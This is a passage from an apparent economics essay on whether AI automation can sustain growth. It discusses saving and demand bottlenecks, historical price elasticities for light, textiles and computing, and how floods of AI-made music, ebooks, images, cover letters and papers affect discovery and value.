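Before breakaway, rapid automation can undermine itself by destroying workers' savings before owners' savings are large enough to replace them. In *Robots Are Us*, breakaway is impossible because the owners are retirees who spend everything. Whether the reply works therefore depends on how much real owners save. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to concentrate wealth ever more among the descendants of today's most patient AI investors, in which case there would be plenty of savers.

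But the same savers make the demand bottleneck more likely. The breakaway condition concerns only whether there is enough money to build the next machines, not whether companies will find customers for what those machines produce. An economy could meet it easily and still run into the problem Rungcharoenkitkul describes.

### Governments as savers

A government could also do the saving. Benzell and colleagues say that taxes and transfers could maintain the capital stock and share the gains between generations. People who are young when the breakthrough happens gain a lot, so the government could tax part of that gain and invest it for people born later. Cruder policies can backfire in their model. Restricting the supply of labour makes people worse off, and weak intellectual property rights that let companies copy code freely make a long-run decline more likely.

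Kotlikoff doubts that such a policy would be easy to enforce, because owners who feared confiscation would move their capital abroad. Capital flight is a serious problem for any one country, but it matters less for world output, since a factory that moves from Ohio to Singapore still produces goods.

Imas points out that too little consumption and too little saving call for opposite policies. The government should direct income to people who will spend it in the first case and to people who will invest it in the second. He thinks wider ownership of capital, for example through a sovereign wealth fund, could help with both problems, since families would have dividends to spend and assets that grow.

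A fund can't both pay out a dollar and reinvest it. Paying out all its income would support consumer spending but add nothing to the capital stock, and reinvesting it all would do the reverse. The fund's managers could pay out more when interest rates were very low and reinvest more when rates were high, but they would need to distinguish lasting changes in rates from ordinary business cycles.

### Time to adjust

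Imas also objects that a period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives pension funds and governments plenty of time to notice a shortage of capital. This objection is strong against the simulation as written. Faster AI would weaken it, since wages could fall within a decade, but even then retired owners would spend the existing capital gradually over the rest of their lives.

The capital that AI uses might run down sooner than other capital. Computer chips become obsolete much faster than buildings or railways, so an economy that saved too little would soon have fewer working data centres. Interest rates and the price of computing would probably rise before national income fell.

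The warning signs of the demand bottleneck would be less obvious, because growth rises before it falls. A government might not want to change its policies during a boom, and by the time innovation slowed, workers would already have lost much of their share of income.

### Who else could pay for innovation

The bottleneck is weaker if companies can sell an innovation to other companies. In the earlier example, the innovation earned 0.5% of consumer spending. If it earned 0.5% of all spending, including investment, it would bring in 5 units over ten years whether consumers bought 80 units or 50, and the company would go ahead. This is more plausible for a better chip or power station design than for a new restaurant app.

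The state could also pay part of the cost. If a research grant covered 1 of the 3 units, the company would need to recover only 2, and the 2.5 it could earn from the smaller consumer market would be enough. Governments already pay for a lot of basic research for a similar reason, which is that companies can't capture all of its benefits.

Cheaper research would have the same effect as a grant. If AI cut the cost of the innovation from 3 units to 1, the consumer market could fall from 80 to 20 before the project became unprofitable. So the bottleneck depends on how fast the cost of new ideas falls relative to the market for them. BIS does not report how far research costs would have to fall to eliminate the bottleneck in its scenario.

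## What buyers did in the past when goods became cheap

Imas's example of a shrinking economy assumes that households buy only slightly more when goods get cheaper, with a price elasticity below 0.2. He defends this assumption with the history of artificial light, an example from the economist Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics. In Imas's retelling, lighting a home in 1800 cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen 40,000-fold. *AI and economic growth* (Kling, 2025) quotes Garicano's conclusion that people don't use 40,000 times more light: "Maybe 100x. Human demand has limits."

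### Two centuries of light

Garicano's guess is far too low. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated British light use from candle prices in the accounts of Oxford colleges and the Navy, then from gas, paraffin and electricity records. They converted each fuel into lumen-hours, a unit of light. A wax candle gives about 13 lumen-hours for every hour it burns, and a 60-watt bulb about 700. Between 1800 and 2000 the real price of light fell 3,000-fold, and Britain's total use rose 40,000-fold.

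Much of that increase came from a larger population. *Seven centuries of energy services*, an earlier paper by Fouquet and Pearson, estimates that use per person rose 6,500-fold. A later series, summarised in Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*, puts the rise per person at nearly 2,000-fold by 2010. Even the lower figure is about 20 times Garicano's.

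But he is right that light became a small part of the economy. If each person used 6,500 times as much light at one three-thousandth of the price, spending on light per head roughly doubled while income per head rose 15-fold. Light's share of income therefore fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level, or to about a quarter using the larger quantities from 2012.

Jeffrey Tsao, a physical scientist at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, and his colleagues Waide and Saunders reached a different conclusion in *The World's Appetite for Light* (2008). They found that light use is proportional to GDP divided by the price of light, across three centuries and six continents. That would make the price elasticity of demand about one and the share of GDP spent on light constant. Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* puts that share at 0.72%.

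Their own British figures don't stay close to it. Multiplying use per person by price, and dividing by GDP per person, gives these shares:

| Year | Light used per person (million lumen-hours) | Price per million lumen-hours (2005 dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.0006 | 29,253 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | 0.0027 | 14,846 | 1.7% |
| 1850 | 0.013 | 1,386 | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 0.27 | 520 | 2.1% |
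| 1950 | 5.0 | 20.9 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 46.4 | 2.1 | 0.3% |

In 1800, the average Briton used as much light as one wax candle gives burning for about 210 hours a year. In 2000, the average Briton used as much as seven or eight 60-watt bulbs burning day and night, counting light in offices, shops and streets. A formula can fit consumption well over such a wide range and still be off by a factor of two or three in a given year. For 2000, it predicts 102 million lumen-hours per Briton, more than twice the actual figure, though it is nearly right for the US in 2001. Tsao and colleagues warn that the historical estimates are much less reliable than the modern ones, so the swings in the data before 1900 may be partly error.

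Fouquet and Pearson doubt that a single price elasticity of demand for light could hold across such different stages of development. They estimate that the elasticity rose to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and then fell rapidly. In the nineteenth century, the price of light fell more than thirtyfold and total use rose 500-fold, as gas reached the towns and cheap paraffin lamps reached poorer households. In the twentieth century, the price fell nearly 100-fold more and use rose about 80-fold, so real spending on light barely changed even though the economy grew more than sixfold.

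Imas's assumption suits the stage of this history when buyers already have enough of a good. Studies that Fouquet and Pearson cite find that people in developed countries who get more efficient bulbs use enough extra light to cancel 5–20% of the energy saving, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.2. Among poor households in rural India in the 1990s, the figure was between 50% and 200%. Imas in effect assumes that demand for everything AI might make cheaper will respond as weakly as demand for light does in developed countries.

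### Cloth, steel, cars and food

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen found the same sequence in American cotton textiles, steel and cars, which he studied over periods of a century or more. In each, demand was elastic at first and the industry hired more workers as it mechanised. Later, demand became inelastic and further mechanisation reduced employment. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth, yet the number of weavers went up.

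Bessen explains this by the way buyers differ in what they will pay. Suppose 100 households would each buy one good coat at the right price:

| Price of a coat | Households that buy | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 | $1,000 |
| $100 | 30 | $3,000 |
| $50 | 80 | $4,000 |
| $25 | 98 | $2,450 |

When coats keep getting cheaper, the early price cuts bring in many new customers. By the last cut, nearly everyone already owns a coat, so it mostly saves money for people who would have bought one anyway.

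*100 Years of U.S. Consumer Spending* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2006) reports that food fell from about 43% of the average family's spending in 1901 to 13% in 2002–03, and clothing from 14% to about 4%. Falling prices are only part of the reason, because families spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price stays the same. The food figures alone therefore don't reveal the price elasticity.

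Kling thinks lighting is a poor guide to AI because the light bulb did not raise productivity everywhere. But he accepts the wider pattern, in which productivity has grown faster than demand in food and manufactured goods, while demand has grown faster than productivity in health care and education, and spending has shifted toward those two sectors.

If demand saturates once a good becomes cheap enough, faster progress would bring saturation sooner. Victorian light took a century to become 30 times cheaper. A good whose price fell a little over 22% a year relative to other prices would do so in about 13 years.

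### Jevons and cheaper inputs

People who expect cheap AI to create its own demand often cite William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increase total coal consumption. A better engine makes steam power cheaper, he reasoned, and factories and railways then use so much more of it that they burn more coal overall. Many of his contemporaries expected Britain to burn less coal as engines improved, an expectation Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

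Suppose a mill burns 100 tonnes of coal a year, and a new engine does the same work with half as much. If the mill keeps its output the same, it burns 50 tonnes. If cheaper power leads it to run twice as many looms, it burns 100 tonnes again, and if it runs three times as many, it burns 150. Ignoring other costs, Jevons's claim that more efficient engines increase coal use holds only when the price elasticity of demand for power is above one.

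Fouquet has proposed a few British cases that may meet this condition: nineteenth-century lighting, the haulage of goods between 1715 and the 1930s, and passenger travel for about 80 years from the 1840s. The modern studies that Fouquet and Pearson review mostly find smaller effects, with energy use falling after efficiency improves. Fouquet and Pearson also cite research by Robert Ayres and others which suggests that radical inventions like the steam engine produce large responses, while improvements to existing devices produce small ones. AI could well be a radical invention in this sense.

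Jevons's argument is about how much of an input people use, but total growth depends on the share of their spending that goes to goods that are getting cheaper. Britons used 80 times more light over the twentieth century, yet light added less and less to economic growth.

### Computing

Computers are the closest precedent for AI. The Yale economist William Nordhaus reports in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Consumers responded strongly, but not enough to transform their budgets. Between 1990 and 2012, the price of the information equipment that American households buy fell by about 21% a year relative to other goods, while its share of their spending rose by 4.7% a year. Over those 22 years, the price fell to about a hundredth of its original level or less, and the share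 nearly tripled from a small base.

Business demand for computers went through something like Bessen's two stages. Nordhaus calculates that it was elastic from 1965 to 1989, close to the line between elastic and inelastic in the 1990s, and inelastic from 2000 to 2015. Computers and related equipment made up 0.7% of private capital in 1990 and 0.5% in 2012, although they had become far more powerful.

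That decline has since reversed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment recently returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s. AI data centres are an obvious reason. Buyers found a new use for a good whose demand had looked saturated, so Bessen's stages do not always run in one direction.

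### How a good's share of spending changes

To see what these elasticities would mean for growth, imagine an economy that makes two kinds of good, AI-made goods (A) and everything else (B), from one fixed pool of workers and machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how buyers respond when A gets cheaper relative to B:

quantity of A ÷ quantity of B = k × (price of A ÷ price of B)^(−σ)

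Here k is a constant that reflects tastes. Multiplying both sides by the price ratio turns quantities into spending:

spending on A ÷ spending on B = k × (price of A ÷ price of B)^(1 − σ)

If σ is below one, the exponent is positive, so A's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper. If σ is above one, its share rises. If σ is one, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price and the share stays the same.

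Suppose AI-made goods start with 20% of spending and their productivity grows by 30% a year, against 1% for everything else. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%. Under competition, the price of AI-made goods relative to other goods falls each year by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.287.

The ratio of spending on AI-made goods to spending on everything else starts at 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. If σ is 0.5, the ratio is divided by the square root of 1.287 each year. After 20 years it is 0.02, so AI-made goods are about 2% of spending, and growth is 1.6%. If σ is 1.5, the ratio is multiplied by the same factor each year and reaches 3.12 after 20 years. AI-made goods are then 76% of spending, and growth is 23%.

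| Year | Share of AI-made goods, σ = 0.5 | Total growth | Share of AI-made goods, σ = 1.5 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.8% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 12% | 4.4% | 32% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 7% | 2.9% | 47% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 2% | 1.6% | 76% | 23.0% |

The economy uses all its capacity in both cases. With σ at 0.5, people end up with nearly 19 times as many AI-made goods as they started with and spend almost all their money on other things. The slowdown comes from their preferences, not a shortage of income.

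In the fast case, buyers have to want about 720 times as many AI-made goods and, because the pool of workers and machines is fixed, accept nearly two thirds less of everything else. That is hard to believe if "everything else" includes housing, meals and nursing. It is more plausible if AI-made goods can replace those things, for instance if robots do the nursing, but then the slow part would have been less than 80% of the economy to begin with.

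Growth never quite reaches the explosive threshold even in the fast case, because an average of 30% and 1% must be below 30%. Growth also depends heavily on the slowest sector's speed. If everything else improved by 10% a year instead of 1%, growth after 20 years would be almost 11% with σ at 0.5.

Similar arithmetic applies to cheap software. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that software is about 2% of the US economy, so making all of it free would raise output by a limited amount. In the two-good economy with σ at 0.5, the one-time gain would be about 4%.

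### Nordhaus's test of consumer spending

Nordhaus checked which of these cases looks more like the US by testing whether consumers had shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, as they would if σ were above one. He used Bureau of Economic Analysis data on spending and prices from 1929 onwards for up to about 90 categories, from owner-occupied housing to food that farm families grow for themselves. For each period, he estimated how a category's share of spending changed when its relative price changed.

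In the formula above, his slope corresponds to 1 − σ. A positive slope means that goods gained share when they got dearer and lost it when they got cheaper. The last column of this table puts each implied σ into the 20-year example:

| Period | Nordhaus's slope | Implied σ | Growth after 20 years in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.9% |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1% |
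| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 5.5% |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 | 11.8% |
| Four periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 | 3.5% |
| 1929–2012 as a whole | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.8% |

Nordhaus concludes that consumers' choices have slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and he finds no sign of a demand-driven acceleration in the data. He adds that even very elastic demand could not produce a singularity by itself, because growth would level off at the pace of the fastest sector.

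Nordhaus also looked at six kinds of information goods from 1990 to 2012. All six got cheaper relative to other goods. Internet services, information equipment and telephones gained share of spending, while video equipment, photographic equipment and another telecommunications category lost it. Their combined share rose, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand.

The conclusion is reasonable for the twentieth century but weaker for the present. The slope for 1990–2013, the period with the most information goods, has the opposite sign from the others, though it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The method also assumes that the goods people buy more of as they get richer are no more likely than others to rise in price. Health care and education violate that assumption, since people want more of both as their incomes grow and both have risen in price. Some of the shift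 that Nordhaus attributes to prices may therefore come from rising incomes, in which case the true σ is higher than his estimate.

The test covers only what households buy, and Nordhaus calculates that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. His measure of growth also depends on official price data. His earlier research on lighting found that traditional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. In the singularity paper, he considers a similar error for consumer information technology, which is about 2.5% of GDP. He writes that if statisticians missed 10% a year of improvement there, they would understate productivity growth by 0.025% a year. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, more than twice the drag he finds from changing shares.

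Nobody seems to have rerun the test on recent spending. Nordhaus published the final paper in 2021, but the consumption data he posted with it date from June 2014. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates several of his production indicators every month, but its updates don't include a measure of consumer spending shares. Of the lab's 12 indicators in July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation (capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets), four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

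### Goods that nobody had invented yet

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that his grandchildren's main problem would be how to fill their leisure, because technology would have met their economic needs. Nordhaus remarks that nearly a century later people show no sign of having had enough goods or leisure. Imas lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games among the things people have come to want since 1930.

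Past elasticities can't capture demand for new goods well, because economists estimate them from goods that already exist. Nordhaus's regression for 1929–2012, which gives some of the strongest evidence of inelastic demand, covers only 48 categories, compared with 90 for the period since 1990. It leaves out anything that had no separate category in 1929. Even with perfect measurements of the demand for radios and cinema tickets, a forecaster in that year could not have used them to predict the demand for internet access.

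A category's share of spending can also fall while people want more of what it provides. The share spent on photographic equipment fell by about 6% a year between 1990 and 2012, but people were taking far more photographs, using phones. Nordhaus cites an estimate by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that the number of photos worldwide had risen 20-fold.

New goods would have to arrive quickly to keep growth up. In the example with σ at 0.5, the share of spending on AI-made goods falls by nearly two percentage points in the first year. To hold growth at 6.8%, newly invented AI-made products would have to attract almost 2% of all spending that year. Phones, telecommunications services and internet access together took 2.3% of American consumer spending in 2015, and AI would have to create something nearly that big every year. If AI also sped up invention, though, the historical pace would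 be a poor guide to how quickly new goods could arrive.

The new goods would also have to be things that AI can keep making more cheaply. Air travel was a new want, but it needs aircraft, fuel and space at airports, so extra spending on flights did not go to a sector whose productivity grew by 30% a year. Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* that much of Europe's spending is shifting to care, tourism and public services, where productivity rises slowly. If AI invents a therapy that takes a nurse an hour to give, most of the new spending may go to nurses.

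Demand for a longer life may be the least likely to run out. A family with two refrigerators has little use for a third, but a person who has gained an extra healthy year usually wants another, and wants it more if she can afford to enjoy it. Health care has grown from about 5% of US GDP in 1960 to about 18% now, even though its price rose relative to other things. Kling thinks AI could eventually make productivity in health care and education grow faster than demand for them, which would break the pattern of the past century, but he would bet this is at least two or three decades away.

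People can also respond to abundance by working less. Keynes predicted this and was partly right, since the average working week in rich countries is much shorter than it was in the nineteenth century. When people take more free time as they get richer, GDP is lower than it would be if they kept working the same hours. If a worker's hourly pay doubled and she then halved her hours, her contribution to GDP would not change, although she might be much happier.

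## Markets already flooded with AI-made work

New products can support growth only if buyers discover them, but macroeconomists mostly leave this step out. In the growth models, every unit of output reaches a user, and in the models with weak spending, buyers are short of money but always know what is on sale.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that taking in information uses up people's time, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". AI makes books and songs cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more hours in the day to read or listen to them. Authors released about 300,000 new ebooks a month on Amazon in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Spending ten seconds on each title would take more than 830 hours, which is longer than the roughly 730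 hours in a month.

More books can still be good for readers. Suppose 100 novels come out each month and a reader would enjoy 10 of them. AI then adds 200 novels, of which she would enjoy another 10. If a friend who knows her taste perfectly picks for her, she has twice as many novels to enjoy. If she picks at random, she now likes one novel in 15 instead of one in 10. At 20 minutes per sample, she needs about five hours to find a good one, up from a little over three. So the effect of a flood depends on how many of the new items people want and how well they can pick those out.

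### Music

The French streaming service Deezer has run an AI detector on its uploads since January 2025. No other major service has published comparable figures, according to Anadolu's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms. What comes next for artists?*. Deezer (2026) reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day in June 2026, which was more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. At three minutes a track, one day's AI-made uploads would take about half a year to play.

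These tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Typically, someone had used software to play a track repeatedly and collect the royalties. If that share was the same in 2026, real people listening to AI music could account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

But comparing AI music's share of uploads (half) with its share of listening (1–3%) understates demand for it. Uploads are all new, whereas streams include decades of older recordings. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which it says is why they get so few plays. The listening figure therefore measures how AI music does without that promotion.

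There is a little evidence from streaming services other than Deezer. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their library. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none in their playlists. Because libraries are large, the 57% could reflect a very small share of AI tracks. If each library held 500 songs and AI tracks were scattered at random, 57% of people would have at least one even if only one song in 600 was AI-made.

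Poor sound is probably not the main obstacle to demand for AI music, since 97% of people in Deezer's 2025 blind test couldn't tell AI songs from a human one. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like but feel much less attached to the artists, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

Even popular AI songs might add little to spending. Streaming services usually divide a pool of subscription money according to plays. If the pool is $10,000 and AI tracks get 3% of genuine plays, their uploaders receive $300 that would have gone to other musicians. AI music increases the pool only if it attracts new subscribers or leads existing ones to pay more.

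### Books

The best evidence on whether useful output rises with total output is Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). They counted about ten million ebooks that appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2025 and drew a random sample of more than 330,000. They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of these through an AI detector, and measured readership by the number of customer ratings, which closely tracks sales.

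Monthly book releases were steady at about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Detected AI use was near zero until the end of 2022, reached 30% of new titles in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. Copyright registrations and ISBNs haven't surged, so the increase is mainly in self-published ebooks.

Most of these books have few readers. The average AI book had 6 ratings, and the average human-written book had 82. Part of the gap arises because AI books are newer and concentrated in certain categories, but after adjusting for both, Reimers and Waldfogel still find that AI books have 61% fewer ratings.

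Readers nevertheless gained something. Reimers and Waldfogel find no improvement that they can link to the influx among each month's 200 most-read new books in a category, but further down the ranking, the book in any given position got better. They estimate that AI books raised the *consumer surplus* from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay. The 2025 gain could be from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The abstract of a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest and gives no figure.

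So a tripling of releases brought a gain of several per cent. This may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that readers choose among all the books on sale and spend no time looking. But the readership of human-written books stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, and it should have fallen if the extra releases had made good books much harder to find.

AI books are also catching up in number of ratings. In eight smaller categories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied in full, AI books got about 11% as many ratings as human-written ones in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Much of the remaining gap exists because inexperienced and less successful authors use AI more. Among books by the same author, the gap is 35% to 40% as large.

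Another study, which Krass summarises for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that AI books took revenue and top sales ranks from other books through volume rather than quality. This is hard to reconcile with the steady readership that Reimers and Waldfogel find, because lost sales should have led to fewer ratings. If the displacement is real, some of the extra output only replaces books that people would otherwise have bought.

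### Images

AI has displaced more human work in pictures. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares how sales and production changed in the parts of a large stock-image marketplace where AI images arrived and the parts where they didn't. AI images crowded out production of other images, but so many new AI sellers entered that the quality and variety of the images people bought rose.

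*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that on Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, artists who drew characters from franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than other artists did. They also avoided tags common on AI pictures and branched out into other franchises. A count of new AI pictures would not show the drop in these artists' uploads.

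### Job applications

A cover letter has value only if it helps an employer choose among applicants. Writing a good one used to take effort, so a well-tailored letter suggested that the applicant was able or keen, which economists call a signal. AI now lets anyone send one in seconds.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. She and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Employers were willing to pay much more for workers with well-tailored applications before such models became common, but not afterwards.

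Galdin and Silbert then modeled the site and removed all the information that employers used to get from the letters. In this simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the assumption that AI makes letters completely uninformative, so they are probably close to a worst case for AI's effect through letters alone.

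*Labor market signals* (2026) reports broadly similar results from two field experiments. AI improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvement was mainly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

Individual cover letters have improved, but together they have become less useful to employers. An employer with one vacancy hires one person no matter how many good letters arrive. Extra letters would help only if employers could learn more about the applicants from them, and employers now learn less.

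### Scientific papers

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting on its public submissions page. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions for each of the two previous meetings, and increases of 50% and 66% at two related conferences, SODA and ITCS. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years, though growing interest in AI as a subject must explain some of the increase.

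STOC also changed its rules for 2027, so its totals aren't strictly comparable with those of earlier years. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. These rules should have discouraged submissions, but the organisers also told authors that they could use AI, which may have encouraged them. The organisers treat papers without a video by 16 November as withdrawn, so the number under review may be below 1,665.

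The STOC committee expects many more mediocre papers. AI has also made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and the committee doubts that people who do this could answer questions about their own results. Useful output in this field may therefore have risen a great deal, but too few people can take it in. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have had about 24 to read at the old volume and would have about 50 now.

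The imbalance was more extreme when OpenAI published 722 mathematics and physics manuscripts in October 2026. Nearly all the results came from one instruction to one AI agent, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro plan, Toyo Keizai reports. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors. Peter Woit, a physicist in Columbia University's mathematics department, called the release a "slopocalypse" and argued that even if every result was right, many experts would have to spend months checking them, according to L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*. If one expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 14 working years.

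Computers can do some of the checking and had already checked part of the set. That considerably reduces the backlog, but somebody still has to work out which results matter and what else follows from them.

STOC's video rule is partly a response to the same problem employers have with cover letters. A polished paper no longer shows that its authors understand the work, so the organisers ask authors for something AI can't easily do for them. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

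### Companies that must find their customers

Some economists have put discovery into a model of the whole economy. Guerron Quintana, Mikami and Nosal (2024), in *The macroeconomic implications of the Gen-AI economy*, assume that a company can sell only to the customers on its list, and that it has to spend on marketing to add to that list. In words:

customers now = customers last period − those who left + company's share of all marketing × number of new customers looking

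Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and loses 100 of them. If 2,000 new customers are looking and the company does 5% of all marketing, it gains 100 and stays the same size. If every company doubles its marketing, this company's share is still 5%, and no company gains more customers than before. Total sales can rise only if more customers are looking.

In the model, these customers are retailers, who pay to search for suppliers. The AI-intensive part of the economy provides their search services and all marketing. When AI improves, searching gets cheaper, more retailers enter the market, and more goods reach households.

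In a model by Guerron Quintana and colleagues, raising productivity by 11% in the AI-intensive sector, which is less than a tenth of the economy, raises GDP by 7% within ten years and by about 9% eventually. They chose the 11% to reproduce Goldman Sachs's estimate of a 7% gain, so the 7% is not a separate forecast. Comparing versions of the model is more informative. If AI only makes companies' inputs cheaper, and finding customers takes no effort, GDP eventually rises by about 4%, so making customers easier to find provides about half of the full model's gain. If they also remove the links through which sectors buy from one another, GDP rises by 0.3%.

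This result supports the view that AI will solve the discovery problem, but only because the model assumes that it does. In the model, more AI always makes search easier, and no retailer ever has to sort through 60 identical offers. The gain is also a one-time rise of 9% spread over more than 16 years, so it has little bearing on growth of 30% a year.

AI could also divide a market in two by making some versions of a product almost free to produce while leaving the others as expensive as before. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) uses the term "non-convex" because costs then jump at some point along the quality scale, whereas an ordinary fall in costs makes every version somewhat cheaper.

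Suppose an illustrator charges $60 for a picture that buyers rate 6 out of 10 and $70 for one they rate 7. A client pays $10 more for the better picture. If AI makes a 6 for a few cents, the better picture costs her nearly $70 more, and she may settle for the 6. Illustrators whose work is only a little better than AI's lose their customers, while those who can draw a 9 may keep theirs. In the book data, AI has had little effect at the top, as the example suggests, but human-written books in the middle haven't disappeared.

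The split also happens only if buyers can tell which work is better before they pay. If they can't, an excellent human illustrator has to charge much the same as everyone else and has less reason to put in the extra effort.

### Letting AI do the sorting

The obvious reply is that AI can search as well as produce. Recommendation systems already choose most of what many people see online, and an AI agent could read all 300 novels in the earlier example overnight. Simon anticipated this reply when he argued that an information system saves people attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An agent that reads 300 novels and recommends three would easily meet that test.

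Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the novels the reader would enjoy and wrongly recommends 10% of the others. Before the flood it recommends 18 books, of which she likes half. Afterwards it recommends 46, of which she likes 18, or 39%. She still finds a good book in fewer than three tries on average, compared with about 15 without the agent. For half the list to be good again, the agent would have to wrongly recommend only about 6% of the books she wouldn't like. A moderately good filter can therefore undo most of the harm, though it has to keep improving as the flood grows.

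Some filters work in practice. Deezer says that its detector misses only about 2 AI tracks in 1,000, and it plans to let listeners remove AI songs from their search results starting in December 2026. But this filter sorts music by how it was made, so it removes AI songs that a listener would have loved along with the junk. The rise in the quality of stock images sold is better evidence that filtering can work, because it suggests that buyers found the good images. Reimers and Waldfogel say that star ratings also help readers, since AI books have lower ratings on average.

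STOC lets its reviewers use AI to check proofs and earlier work. Proofs suit an AI reader well because anyone can check each step. Hiring is harder because, although a client's agent could read 60 applications in seconds, the text would contain little information about the applicants if they all used similar tools to write it. The client would have to get that information elsewhere, such as from a paid trial task or past customers.

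Agents that shop for their users might help most where products are easy to compare, such as insurance policies or the bookings on Chen's travel site. It is less clear whether an agent could persuade someone to want a kind of product she has never tried.

### From uploads to GDP

Work that nobody finds adds almost nothing to GDP, so the number of songs can double while the music industry's sales stay flat. If people had the same trouble finding new products across the whole economy, growth would probably be slower than the technology allows. That alone wouldn't make output shrink, since people could keep buying what they already knew.

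These floods also happen because producers lose very little on work that nobody wants. Someone who uploads 1,000 songs that nobody hears has no reason to stop, but a car company would lose millions on 1,000 unsold cars and cut production. Unsold output on the scale of Deezer's uploads is therefore unlikely in industries that use a lot of steel, energy or land, even if AI and robots make those industries much more productive.

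Most spending goes to things that people already know they want. Families know they would like lower heating bills or a bigger flat without help from a recommendation system. They can spend money on these instead of new songs, and AI might make some of them cheaper. Music, ebooks and stock images show the problem at its worst because they are small industries whose platforms accept work from almost anyone.

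Discovery would matter more if growth depended on new kinds of goods. In the earlier two-good example, newly invented AI products had to attract almost 2% of all spending in a year to stop growth from slowing. Households would have to hear about, try and come to trust these products within months. Businesses could probably move faster, because a company that buys chips or turbines employs people to compare suppliers. An economy that put most of its output into machines would therefore depend much less on discovery than one that had to sell new pastimes to households.

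## What is being paid for AI, and what households earn, so far

Spending on AI has more than doubled every year since 2023, even though the price of AI of any given quality has collapsed. Whether this growth can continue depends partly on why customers spent more as prices fell. Some of the best evidence comes from a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models.

### Cheaper models, similar bills

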